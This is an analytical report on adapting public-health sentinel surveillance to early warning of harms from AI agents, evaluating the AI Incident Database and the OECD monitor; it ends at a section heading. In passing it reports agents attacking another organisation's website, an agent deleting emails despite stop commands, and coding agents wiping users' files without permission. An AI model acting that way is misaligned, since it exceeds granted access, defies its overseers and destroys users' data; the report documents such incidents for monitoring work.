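# Sentinel surveillance for early warning of harms from autonomous AI agents

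## What sentinel surveillance is and how surveillance systems are judged

Sentinel surveillance is the close, regular monitoring of a few selected places or groups to notice change early, without trying to count every case. Public health agencies use it mostly for infectious diseases. Several thousand American clinics report each week how many of their patients have flu-like symptoms, and a rise in the share of such patients is one of the public signs that a flu season has begun. The same approach might give early warning of harms from AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited human direction. Whether it can depends on which agents and users are monitored, where the data come from and what counts as a case. Epidemiologists have worked on the same problems for decades, and much of their vocabulary applies to AI agents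 too.

A surveillance system continuously collects, analyses and passes on data about harmful events so that someone can act. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, by German, Lee and colleagues, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in July 2001, includes action in its definition of surveillance. By that standard, even a complete archive of incidents is not surveillance if nobody consults it before making decisions.

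### Forms of surveillance

In passive reporting, a public health agency counts the cases of listed diseases that doctors and laboratories send in, without looking for others itself. This is cheap and in principle covers everyone, but it misses cases that busy doctors and laboratory staff fail to report.

In active case finding, staff ask for reports of cases rather than wait for them. German and colleagues describe a comparison in Vermont, where the health department already received unsolicited reports and then added weekly telephone calls to a random sample of medical practices. Kentucky used active solicitation for hepatitis A in 1983, at a direct cost of $3,764 for staff and $535 for telephone calls. The calls found nine cases that passive reporting would have missed, and preventive treatment of those patients' contacts averted an estimated seven more. The direct cost was about $480 for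 each extra case found.

Event-based monitoring uses unstructured material such as news stories, online posts, rumours and calls from worried hospital staff. Analysts sift through it and try to establish which reports are real. In February 2003, ProMED, an email service for infectious-disease specialists, circulated a query about a rumoured epidemic in Guangzhou, which turned out to be SARS. Event-based monitoring can be very fast and can detect a problem that nobody has named yet, but the volume of reports depends on what journalists and internet users find worth mentioning.

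A sentinel network gives up broad coverage to get regular data. The agency chooses which places, groups or systems to watch, called sentinel sites, and receives the same data from each on a fixed schedule, even in weeks when nothing happens. If a sentinel clinic reports 400 patients and no fevers, the agency knows that the clinic saw patients and recorded no fevers among them. In a passive system, a lack of reports can mean either that there were no cases or that nobody filled in the form.

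### From a clinic visit to a published alarm

The American flu network, ILINet, for example, consists of about 4,000 outpatient providers, who reported more than 124 million patient visits in the 2024–25 season. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, a visit counts as "influenza-like illness" if the patient has a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) and a cough or a sore throat, with no laboratory test required. Each week someone at the clinic enters the number of such patients by age group and the total number of patients seen, following CDC's *ILINet Workfolder with Instructions on Reporting in ILINet*.

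The total serves as a denominator, the amount of use or exposure that turns a count into a rate. CDC's *U.S. Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet)*, for example, gives weekly figures from the providers that break down all their visits by age. In week 40 of 2025, those providers saw about 2.08 million patients, of whom roughly 29,000, or 1.4%, had flu-like illness. Adults aged 25 to 49 had more of these cases than children under five (about 7,900 compared with 6,000), but they also made far more visits (655,569 compared with 113,310). The children were therefore worse affected, with a rate of 5.3% compared with 1.2% for the adults.

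CDC staff then combine the state figures, weighting each state by its population, and compare the national percentage with a baseline:

baseline = mean share of flu-like visits in non-influenza weeks + 2 standard deviations

The baseline calculation covers the three most recent seasons. A week counts as non-influenza if it falls in a run of at least two weeks that each contributed less than 2% of the season's positive specimens in public health laboratories. Adding two standard deviations limits false alarms from ordinary fluctuation. For 2025–26 the national baseline was 3.1%, while CDC's regional baselines ranged from 2.0% in Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska to 4.5% in the region that includes New York and New Jersey. A week at 3% would therefore have set off the alarm in Kansas but not in New York.

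In that season, the national share rose from 2.2% to 2.9% in the week ending 29 November, still below the threshold (Becker's Hospital Review, *3 states with high virus levels*). It crossed the threshold in the week ending 6 December, when it reached 3.2% (Becker's Hospital Review, *Flu admissions hit 3rd-highest early season level in 15 years*). Three weeks later, it was 8.2% (RT Magazine, *cdc influenza update 2025 week 52*, 2026).

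Reporting took up some of those three weeks. The following year, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for the week ending 21 November came out nine days later, on 30 November, with a warning that all the data were preliminary. The next report came out six days after its week ended. It put flu-like illness at about 5% of visits and listed 30 states with high or very high levels, according to the Associated Press story *Flu is surging across the US, fueled by shopping and holiday gatherings* (2026) on ABC News. If the delay was similar in December 2025, the public had roughly two weeks' notice of the 8.2% week.

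ILINet gave no advance warning of the first serious cases. In the last week of November 2025, when clinic visits were still below the baseline, hospitals admitted about 4,960 flu patients, up from 3,264 the week before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's account of the CDC data. ILINet did give warning of how large the outbreak would become, but many people were already severely ill by then. Anyone who uses the method for a different kind of harm should be clear about whether they expect it to warn of the first serious cases or of the scale of what follows.

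### What counts as a case

A case definition is the written rule for deciding whether an event counts as a case. It may refer to symptoms, laboratory results, or facts about person, place and time, and it often has tiers of certainty such as suspected, probable and confirmed. German and colleagues consider a clear definition essential to a surveillance system, because reports from different places are otherwise hard to compare.

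Polio surveillance uses tiers like these. The global eradication programme treats any child under 15 with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limpness in one or more limbs, as a suspected case. Investigators collect two stool samples. If a laboratory finds wild poliovirus, the case is confirmed. If the samples are missing or late, and the child is still paralysed after 60 days, an expert panel decides whether to class the case as "polio-compatible", a middle tier equivalent to "probable" in other schemes. The programme discards all other suspected cases.

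This wide first tier works because flaccid paralysis is uncommon and serious, which Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues point out in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* makes it possible for health workers to investigate every case. They could not do the same for fever with a cough, which is common and usually not serious.

Suspected cases that turn out not to be polio are still useful. Other conditions also cause limpness, and the polio programme expects at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, so a district that reports none is probably not looking for cases. For other vaccine-preventable diseases, German and colleagues likewise recommend counting the suspected cases that staff investigated and ruled out.

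### The CDC's criteria

CDC's *Guidelines for Evaluating Surveillance Systems* (1988) listed seven attributes by which to judge a system, and the 2001 revision lists nine. Four concern how the system runs: simplicity, flexibility (whether it can adapt when needs change), stability (whether it works when people need it) and acceptability (whether people and organisations are willing to take part). A fifth, data quality, is the completeness and validity of the recorded data. The remaining four are the most directly relevant to early warning: sensitivity, positive predictive value, representativeness and timeliness.

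Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects. Positive predictive value, which the CDC calls "predictive value positive", is the share of reported cases that are true. Suppose that 10,000 people visit a group of clinics, 200 of them have the disease, and the clinics report 150 cases, some of them wrongly. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
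|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | A = 120 | B = 30 | 150 |
| Not reported | C = 80 | D = 9,770 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity = A / (A + C) = 120 / 200 = 60%

Positive predictive value = A / (A + B) = 120 / 150 = 80%

An agency can calculate the second figure from its own files by investigating the 150 reports. The first is much harder to calculate because C consists of the people nobody reported. Evaluators need either an outside source, such as medical records or a separate registry, or a statistical estimate based on the overlap between independent lists. Azofeifa, Stroup and colleagues (2018) faced a severe form of this problem in *Evaluating Behavioral Health Surveillance Systems*, when they adapted the CDC criteria to drug use, drinking and mental illness. For something like suicidal thoughts, there may be no definitive record to check against.

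A surveillance system with low sensitivity can still track trends if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant, as CDC staff noted in 1988. If it consistently catches 20% of cases, reports will double when true cases double. But heightened awareness, a new test or a change in method can alter sensitivity. If publicity raises detection from 20% to 40%, reports will double even if the number of true cases hasn't changed. Ruling out such artefacts is often one of the first steps in an outbreak investigation.

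The word also applies to outbreaks, where it means the ability to detect that one is happening. A system can do this well even if it misses most cases. ILINet, for example, records only a small part of the country's flu but reliably shows the season arriving. German and colleagues recount that when laboratories in Minnesota began to identify the molecular subtypes of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, officials could recognise outbreaks that they would otherwise have missed. Subtyping made it easier to see which cases belonged together.

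Representativeness is how closely the recorded cases resemble the true ones in kind, time, place and people affected. A system can record many cases and still be unrepresentative. Azofeifa and colleagues point out that many emergency departments test only some of their injured patients for alcohol, so the results may not represent injured people in general. Similarly, CDC says that ILINet data may over-represent some groups within a state, and that an outbreak in one area can push a whole state into the "high" band.

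Timeliness is how quickly a surveillance system moves from one step to the next, and an evaluator can measure the interval between any two steps. Evaluators usually start with the time from the onset of illness to the report. The patient must notice the symptoms and find a doctor, the doctor must make a diagnosis or order a test, and someone must send the result on. Further time passes before analysts recognise a trend and officials respond. One study of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, found that a typical case reached health officials 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more, and German and colleagues judge that delay too long for controlling the disease.

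### What the 2004 framework adds

The 2001 guidelines cover all kinds of surveillance, including that of slow-moving chronic diseases. After the anthrax letters that autumn, health departments began building systems meant to detect an attack within days. Many of them used syndromic surveillance, which collects daily data on pharmacy sales, school absences or emergency-room complaints before anyone has a diagnosis. Buehler and colleagues wrote their framework, which the CDC published in May 2004, to test whether such systems work.

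Their timeline begins at exposure, before the onset of illness, and ends when an intervention starts. The milestones in between are symptoms, the patient's first response (such as buying medicine), the capture of that response in a database, processing by the business or hospital that holds the data, transfer to the health agency, analysis, an automated alert and the decision to investigate. An evaluator can use the ten milestones to find where delays occur, which matters because a faster algorithm is of little use if the pharmacy sends its files once a week.

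The framework also applies predictive value to alarms. This is the share of alarms that are real, and it falls sharply when outbreaks are rare. A hypothetical detector runs every day, catches 95% of outbreaks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. With ten outbreaks a year, it will produce on average 9.5 true alarms and about 3.6 false ones annually, so 73% of its alarms are real. With one outbreak in ten years, it will produce on average 0.95 true alarms and about 36 false ones over the decade, and the share falls to under 3%. Buehler and colleagues accept that the predictive value of an alarm for terrorism will stay near zero while attacks remain extremely unlikely.

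They suggest that agencies can still learn something about such a system by testing it on more common events that resemble the rare one. If a detector misses the start of the flu season or an ordinary food-poisoning outbreak, there is little reason to trust it to detect anthrax. They also ask agencies to log every alarm, what staff did about it, and how each outbreak in the area was discovered, including those the system missed. This record also matters when officials want to cite a lack of alarms as evidence that all is well, because that claim is credible only if the system has shown that it can detect outbreaks of the kind and size they are ruling out.

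### Why the criteria pull against each other

If the clinics in the table widened their case definition by dropping one of the required symptoms, they might report 170 of the 200 true cases, along with 170 false ones. Sensitivity would rise from 60% to 85%, but positive predictive value would fall from 80% to 50%, and investigators would have 340 reports to work through instead of 150. The flu network widened its definition somewhat in the 2021–22 season, when CDC staff removed the words "without a known cause other than influenza". Since then, a visit for any respiratory infection with the right symptoms counts, even if the doctor knows the cause is not influenza.

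Confirming cases takes time. Each child's death from flu is investigated individually, and CDC warns that reports may arrive weeks after the death. Faster signals can be less certain. On 27 September 2026, the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers withdrew her earlier judgement that an early flu season was unlikely, because the share of flu tests coming back positive was climbing fast in the Pacific states, although clinic visits still looked normal. Rivers (2026) cautioned in *Second look at flu* that small numbers can mislead, and that the region covering California, Nevada, Arizona and Hawaii had reported only 241 positive tests in the latest week, against about 2,500 in a peak week.

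The signal in the September tests was real. Rivers (2026) reported in *Outbreak Outlook* that by 18 October the national share of positive tests had doubled in three weeks, while flu-like illness accounted for only 2.1% of visits. The 15 November edition was the first to put that figure just above the previous season's baseline, at 3.2%. Someone who acted on the September tests gained seven weeks over someone who waited for clinic visits to rise, but ran a real risk of raising a false alarm.

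A lower threshold speeds up the response but ties up more staff in investigations, so an agency has to weigh speed against staff time when choosing a threshold. More effort does not always improve every attribute. In one trial that German and colleagues cite, active surveillance found more cases than passive reporting but found them no sooner. However, Buehler and colleagues note that a new type of data or a better detection method can improve one attribute without harming another, as the laboratory tests did for flu in 2026.

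### AI agents and two meanings of "open-source"

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a clinic visit is a run, meaning one occasion when somebody sets an agent to work. A case would be a run that did harm, and the case definition would need its own tiers. The denominator matters at least as much as it does for flu, because growth in an agent's use can by itself multiply the reports about it. Publicity can also increase reporting, since users may post about a mishap they would otherwise have ignored after a similar one is widely shared.

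Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A person with a fever usually knows it, and flu is detected within days, but someone whose agent has deleted the wrong files or sent data to a stranger may find out much later or never. Flu surveillance also relies on long experience of how mild and severe illness rise together, but nobody can assume that minor incidents with agents predict serious ones. Early-warning systems in other fields have failed because they made that assumption.

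The phrase "open-source agent incidents" has two meanings. In software, "open source" describes a program whose code anyone can obtain, run and change. In intelligence work and journalism, "open sources" are publicly available information. The phrase can therefore mean incidents involving open-source agents, or incidents that people learned about from public information.

An incident can be "open-source" in one sense but not the other. If a company's proprietary agent wipes a customer's database and the customer complains on social media, the incident is public but the agent is not open-source. A hobbyist's open-source agent might also leak private files from a home server without the hobbyist telling anyone. Both meanings matter for early warning because open-source agents are a population to watch and public sources are a way to find cases. From here on, an "open-source agent" is one built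 on publicly available software that anyone can run and change, whatever model drives it. A "publicly reported incident" is one known from posts, news, code repositories, security advisories or similar open sources, whatever kind of agent was involved.

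## The AI Incident Database tested against California's crash reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs it, and most of its material comes from the press. In public health terms, it is event-based monitoring. Its sensitivity is normally impossible to measure, but self-driving cars are an exception because California requires the companies that test them to report every collision. Researchers could use those reports to check how well the archive reflected events on the road.

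### How an event gets into the database

Anyone can submit a report, which is a source document such as a news article, court filing, company disclosure or social media post. Editors then decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors record allegations and do not try to settle every factual dispute.

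A case has to pass five tests. The source must describe a specific event. An AI system must be identifiable in it, even if the exact model is unknown. The system must have contributed to the harm, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened without it. Someone must have suffered real harm or come close to it, and annoyance does not count. At least one source must support the essential facts.

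Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually don't record one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. They also normally leave out errors that never got beyond testing, security demonstrations without a victim, and ordinary service outages.

One incident can have many reports, because a later article, lawsuit or apology is added to the existing entry. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, nearly five per incident. Editors match reports to incidents by hand, which the paper considers a bottleneck. Repeated failures can also be grouped under one incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "variant", an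 incident with the same system, causes and kind of harm as a known one, to handle the large number of cases expected from generative AI. An agent that made the same mistake for a thousand users might therefore add very little to the number of incidents.

By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the front page of the AI Incident Database was 1828. In that incident, agents that the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was running in late October tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. The highest number is only a rough guide to the database's size, because editors sometimes merge entries. Intake is growing. The quarterly *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026).

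Some of this growth reflects what the editors chose to look for. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to work back through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 entries come from that small country. The AI Incident Database also calls its case criteria "adaptive", and editors keep adding rules, which can increase the number of entries.

### How the researchers compared the two records

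Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether the AIID at least shows when risk is rising or falling. They compared its self-driving car incidents month by month with the collisions that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The AIID sample had 75 incidents, covered by 565 reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. Companies have ten days to report any collision that causes property damage, injury or death to the DMV, according to *AVOID* (2023), a dataset of self-driving vehicle incidents. They must also report each year how many miles their cars drove autonomously. The DMV therefore has a nearly complete count of collisions and the mileage needed to calculate a rate, while the AIID has neither a nearly complete count nor mileage. Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the AIID's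 editorial guide, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project.

The study compared phases as well as monthly counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments often had to act on broad phases such as "acceleration" or "peak" because case counts were unreliable. Abraham and colleagues define six such phases for a type of AI incident. The last column shows how many of the 128 months in the AIID's self-driving series fell into each.

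| Phase | Meaning | Months |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incident on record, which may only mean that nobody noticed one | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | 0 |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the system | 16 |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level | 13 |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and with milder effects | 26 |
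| Rare and mitigated | Few and mild incidents, because controls work | 0 |

An agency could leave the first two phases to routine monitoring and send investigators when a harm reaches the third or fourth.

These definitions depend on rates, but mileage data exist for only part of the period, so the study mostly classified months by their counts. Its formula uses the three-month trend and how far each month's count is from the average. Incidents are so few, about 0.6 a month on average, that even a single incident is above average and no month can be "rare". The 26 "endemic and mitigated" months appear to be those with one incident and no upward trend. Abraham and colleagues state a cut-off of 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which would make those months "unmitigated", but their published figures fit a cut-off of 0.5.

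### What they found

The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Press coverage might have lagged behind the crashes, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and it was not statistically significant.

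The phases agreed in 15.3% of the 85 overlapping months. Some agreement would occur even if the two series had nothing to do with each other, just as two forecasters who both predict rain on most days will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

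A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The AIID could hardly have scored well, because it had no incidents at all in 46 of the 85 months, and the study never put the DMV series in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. If one drops those months, 13 of the remaining 39 match, or 33%, against roughly 21% by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.15, which is still poor. (The study's dates for the overlap, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months, so either the dates or the total must be wrong.)

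Abraham and colleagues also ran an algorithm that splits a series wherever its average seems to change. It found five turning points in the DMV data (April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024) and three in the AIID data (February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024). The AIID therefore showed two of the five real changes and one that the DMV data lack. All the dates lie a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the algorithm considered only every fifth month. The two matches may be luck, because three dates picked at random from the roughly 15 available would match at least two of the DMV dates about a quarter of the time.

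Press coverage gave a misleading picture of risk at the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. In the DMV data, Cruise's collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, risk appeared to rise after the suspension, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media attention. The rise was not statistically significant, but the AIID gave no sign that Cruise had stopped operating its cars.

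### How much did the database miss?

The appendices give a total of 793 DMV collisions, which allows a rough estimate of sensitivity. If all 75 AIID incidents were among them, the database would have recorded about 9% of the collisions. The true share must be lower, because the incidents go back to 2014, while the collision series starts in 2019, and many of the incidents happened outside California or were not collisions. They include a case about the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance features.

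The low share is not surprising, since minor collisions rarely make the news. The AIID could still track trends if that share stayed constant. If it had picked up every California collision with the same probability of 6.5%, it would have had about 0.6 incidents a month, which matches the actual rate. Collisions averaged about nine a month, and assuming a standard deviation of five, the expected correlation between the two monthly counts would be about 0.4. The actual correlation was well below that, at 0.123, so the AIID did not behave like a sample that captures a constant share of collisions.

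The two series define cases differently, which explains part of the gap. A Tesla crash in another state could enter the AIID's series but not the DMV's, so the two would have diverged somewhat even with perfect press coverage. Comparing only California collisions would show how much of the failure is due to press coverage and how much to the choice of incidents.

### Delays

On average, a report appeared 170 days after the incident. A few very late reports pull this figure up, and the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. They use the same curve to correct recent counts for reports that haven't appeared yet, a method called nowcasting. According to the curve, about 59% of reports appear within 30 days of an incident. If the database holds three incidents from a month ago, the corrected estimate is 3 / 0.59, or about five. But the correction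 leaves a count of zero unchanged, and 57% of the months in the series have a recorded count of zero.

The choice of date can reverse a trend. Self-driving cases in the AIID rose by about 44% every 37 months when counted by date of incident, but fell when counted by date of report.

These delays end when an article appears, but an editor must then add it to the AI Incident Database, which can take months. On 23 February 2026, an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete a Meta manager's emails despite commands to stop. According to Atherton, editors added the case between May and July. Fake videos from 2023 that used the footballer Luka Modrić's likeness were added only in the batch for February to April 2026. The original news stories are therefore more useful for early warning than the database.

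### How a flat count can hide a falling rate

From December 2020 to November 2024, the period covered by the mileage data, the cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the AIID recorded 39 self-driving incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. In an average month, with about 490,000 miles, one incident is a rate of 2.1 per million. In August 2023, the busiest month, the cars drove 1.05 million miles, so one incident was a rate of less than 1 per million, or about half the risk for the same count.

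Over the whole period, the monthly count hardly changed, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Over four years that would be a drop of about 1.1, which is large compared with an average of 1.67. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that the growing number of cars, rather than greater danger, accounts for the incidents in the database.

However, the evidence for a real decline is weak, and the calculation doesn't establish that self-driving cars became safer. The p-value is 0.274, so if the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The calculation also counts incidents from outside California but only miles driven in California.

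### Deepfakes, where nobody counts the miles

The study's other case covers 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people) from March 2017 to September 2025, and has no official record to compare with. Since 2021 the median delay has been one day, perhaps because a deepfake usually does its harm in public. The AIID's dating rules may also contribute. When editors can't establish when an incident happened, they may use the date of the first public report, which makes the recorded delay zero.

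Abraham and colleagues used stars in place of mileage. Stars are bookmarks that users give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months, and adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake" to account for swings in public attention. The adjusted risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for 43 months.

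A year's notice would be valuable, but the researchers found the jump in hindsight, and its timing depends on their settings. When they let the algorithm split the series more finely, the main jump moved to January 2023. Stars also measure interest in a tool rather than how often people use it. Between February and September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier stretch, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the tools had collected so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had fallen or the number of stars had just grown faster.

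### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that applying formulas to the database is not enough to determine the phase, and that experts who know the industry should declare it. The press can pick up such declarations quickly. In early 2026 an AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* called the post a study in a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale".

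The researchers test their remedy on the car data. They exclude the Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising the car, and focus on California. They assume that no company would let its cars become more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on the miles driven. They then use the reports to identify when deployment changed, and choose Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that marked the company's arrival, and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

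Abraham and colleagues say in their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, that this kind of reading recovers boundaries "the statistics miss". Their boundaries match the turning points in the DMV series only loosely. February 2016 is before the series begins, June 2022 is six months after the nearest turning point, and October 2023 is two months after the nearest one. Nothing in their reading corresponds to the DMV changes of April 2020, February 2021 or November 2024.

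A bigger problem is that the researchers knew what had happened. Cruise's withdrawal was common knowledge by 2026, and the DMV figures are in the same paper. The researchers deliberately did not use company safety reports, but they could not forget the industry's history. No independent panel took part, and nobody made a forecast that could have turned out wrong.

The assumption that cars never become more dangerous per mile is also a serious weakness for early warning, because experts who make it will attribute every rise in incidents to wider deployment. If a faulty software update doubled the crash rate, they would conclude that the fleet had grown. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment and not in the underlying risk.

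A better test would have several experts name the current phase from the AIID alone, and then compare their answers with later DMV reports. Kappa could also measure how much the experts agree with one another. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar pilot for an easier task, classifying individual incidents. Two experts read the reports independently, and the researchers compared eight language models with the experts.

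### From cars to software agents

Software agents have no public equivalent of the mileage log. A developer can count the runs on its own service, but an open-source agent on someone's home computer may leave no central record. GitHub stars are easy to collect for open-source agents, but they would have the same problems they had for deepfakes.

There is no near-complete list of agent mishaps, so nobody can estimate even a rough upper limit on the AIID's sensitivity to them. Its sensitivity may well be lower for agents than for cars, because agents' mistakes often have no witnesses, unlike collisions on city streets. But agents have far more users than robotaxis, and many of those users post about what goes wrong.

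The database's counts for agents are about as sparse as they were for self-driving cars. Atherton put 11 of the 148 entries for May to July 2026 in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which is fewer than four a month. Some of those entries concern criminals who used AI rather than agents that went wrong. The statistical methods failed on the self-driving series, which had between zero and four incidents a month.

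The AIID's rules also exclude many milder events that would be useful for early warning. If a built-in safeguard stops an agent from wiping a database, the event usually doesn't qualify as a near harm. Misbehaviour in a test is normally excluded too if it affects nobody outside the test. The Trajectory Labs case was included because the agents reached another organisation's website. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to use the label "AI agent systems" only when there is evidence that the system carried out consequential actions in several steps, whatever its maker calls it. This makes the label more reliable, but a brief news story may not contain that evidence.

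Experts would also have less information about agents than about cars. For cars, the company's name and the location were enough to work out who was operating where. An expert on agents would want to know which model was running, what permissions it had and what the user had asked for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) bases its proposal on this gap in public reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

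The experts relied on new operators' first incidents to interpret the car data, and this part of their approach probably carries over best. One well-documented case is enough to move a type of harm out of "no evidenced occurrence", even if the database misses most later cases.

Whether anyone can act on such a warning depends on who runs the agents. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, the company suspended testing within nine days. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfake tools, which people had copied thousands of times before any authority took an interest, and which nobody can recall. A large developer can similarly switch off agents that run on its own servers, but open-source agents are harder to recall, like the deepfake tools.

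## The OECD's automated news monitor

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) collects news reports of harm from AI, as the AI Incident Database does, but uses language models in place of editors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly wealthy members on policy, runs it to track such events in real time. In the second half of 2026, AIM gained about 22 entries a day, roughly 14 times the rate that Atherton reported for the AI Incident Database from May to July. Its size and speed make it an obvious candidate for early warning, but many of its entries do not describe events, and it lists some events many times.

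### From news feed to entry

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor (AIM) gets its news. Event Registry, a news-intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. AIM receives the roughly 1,000 events a day that are tagged with AI concepts such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car".

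OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small language model, reads a summary of each event and removes events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The two models repeat both steps on the text of each article, and the event takes the most common label. For example, if two of an incident's three articles are labelled as hazards, the event is relabelled as a hazard.

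A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles in different outlets and adds metadata such as the country, industry, type of harm and people affected. To catch duplicates, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them covers the same event. All three models were well behind the state of the art by late 2026, so newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

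The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. This is much broader than a near miss, where something has already gone wrong, because a plan or a prediction can also qualify as a hazard.

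The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* put the total at about 16,358 incidents and hazards on 13 July 2026. The OECD page for 14 September had 17,629, the OECD page for 10 November 18,935 and the OECD page for 27 November 19,438. New entries therefore arrived at about 20 a day until mid-September, then 23, then 30. (The methodology page gives the daily average as 10 in one place and 30 in another.)

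Reported incidents rose 50% in four months, but the volume of AI news may have grown too. The front page says incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", and it carried the same sentence in July. This share is a weaker measure than the flu network's share of clinic visits, because its denominator counts news stories rather than uses of AI. Heavy coverage of product launches in a given week would lower the share even if agents were no safer.

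### What single entries do to a trend line

On 13 July, AIM logged as a hazard an open letter in which hundreds of economists, Nobel laureates and technology leaders warned that AI could displace many workers. Each such entry adds to the hazard count, so the count rises when people talk more about risk. The same OECD page lists as hazards a fundraising round by the German arms company Helsing and plans to test a white traffic light for self-driving cars in Rome.

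The hazard count might still be useful if it rose before the incident count, but people often issue warnings because something has already happened, and these warnings raise the hazard count after the harm. In September, for example, AIM logged a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that swarms of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. According to the OECD summary, Amodei cited a recent security incident.

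The Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, tracks cases of AI misbehaving. It counted more than 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June. When the press covered the increase in August, the OECD's AIM recorded the story as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The story therefore added one incident to AIM's count, although the Observatory had found roughly 150 more cases than the month before. Any of the July cases that AIM had already picked up from other news were now counted twice.

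In July, several people complained that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that many developers used as a coding agent, had wiped their files or databases without permission. OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, and eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* names three users. Here too, the OECD's AIM puts all the cases in one record, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*. The AI Incident Database has one record for the engineer Bruno Lemos, *Incident 1672*, and another for the investor Matt Shumer.

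In November, Anthropic's Claude deleted a year's worth of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, who later recovered them. The incident has its own OECD entry, so on a chart it counts as much as all the July deletions together.

The metadata don't help much in finding such cases. AIM lists the task of the GPT-5.6 system that deleted files as "content generation" and gives no level of autonomy. It classifies Claude's deletion as "low-action autonomy", but an OECD entry about software that transcribes meetings as "high-action autonomy". A search filtered for high autonomy would therefore return the transcription software and miss both deletion cases.

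### One break-in, eleven entries

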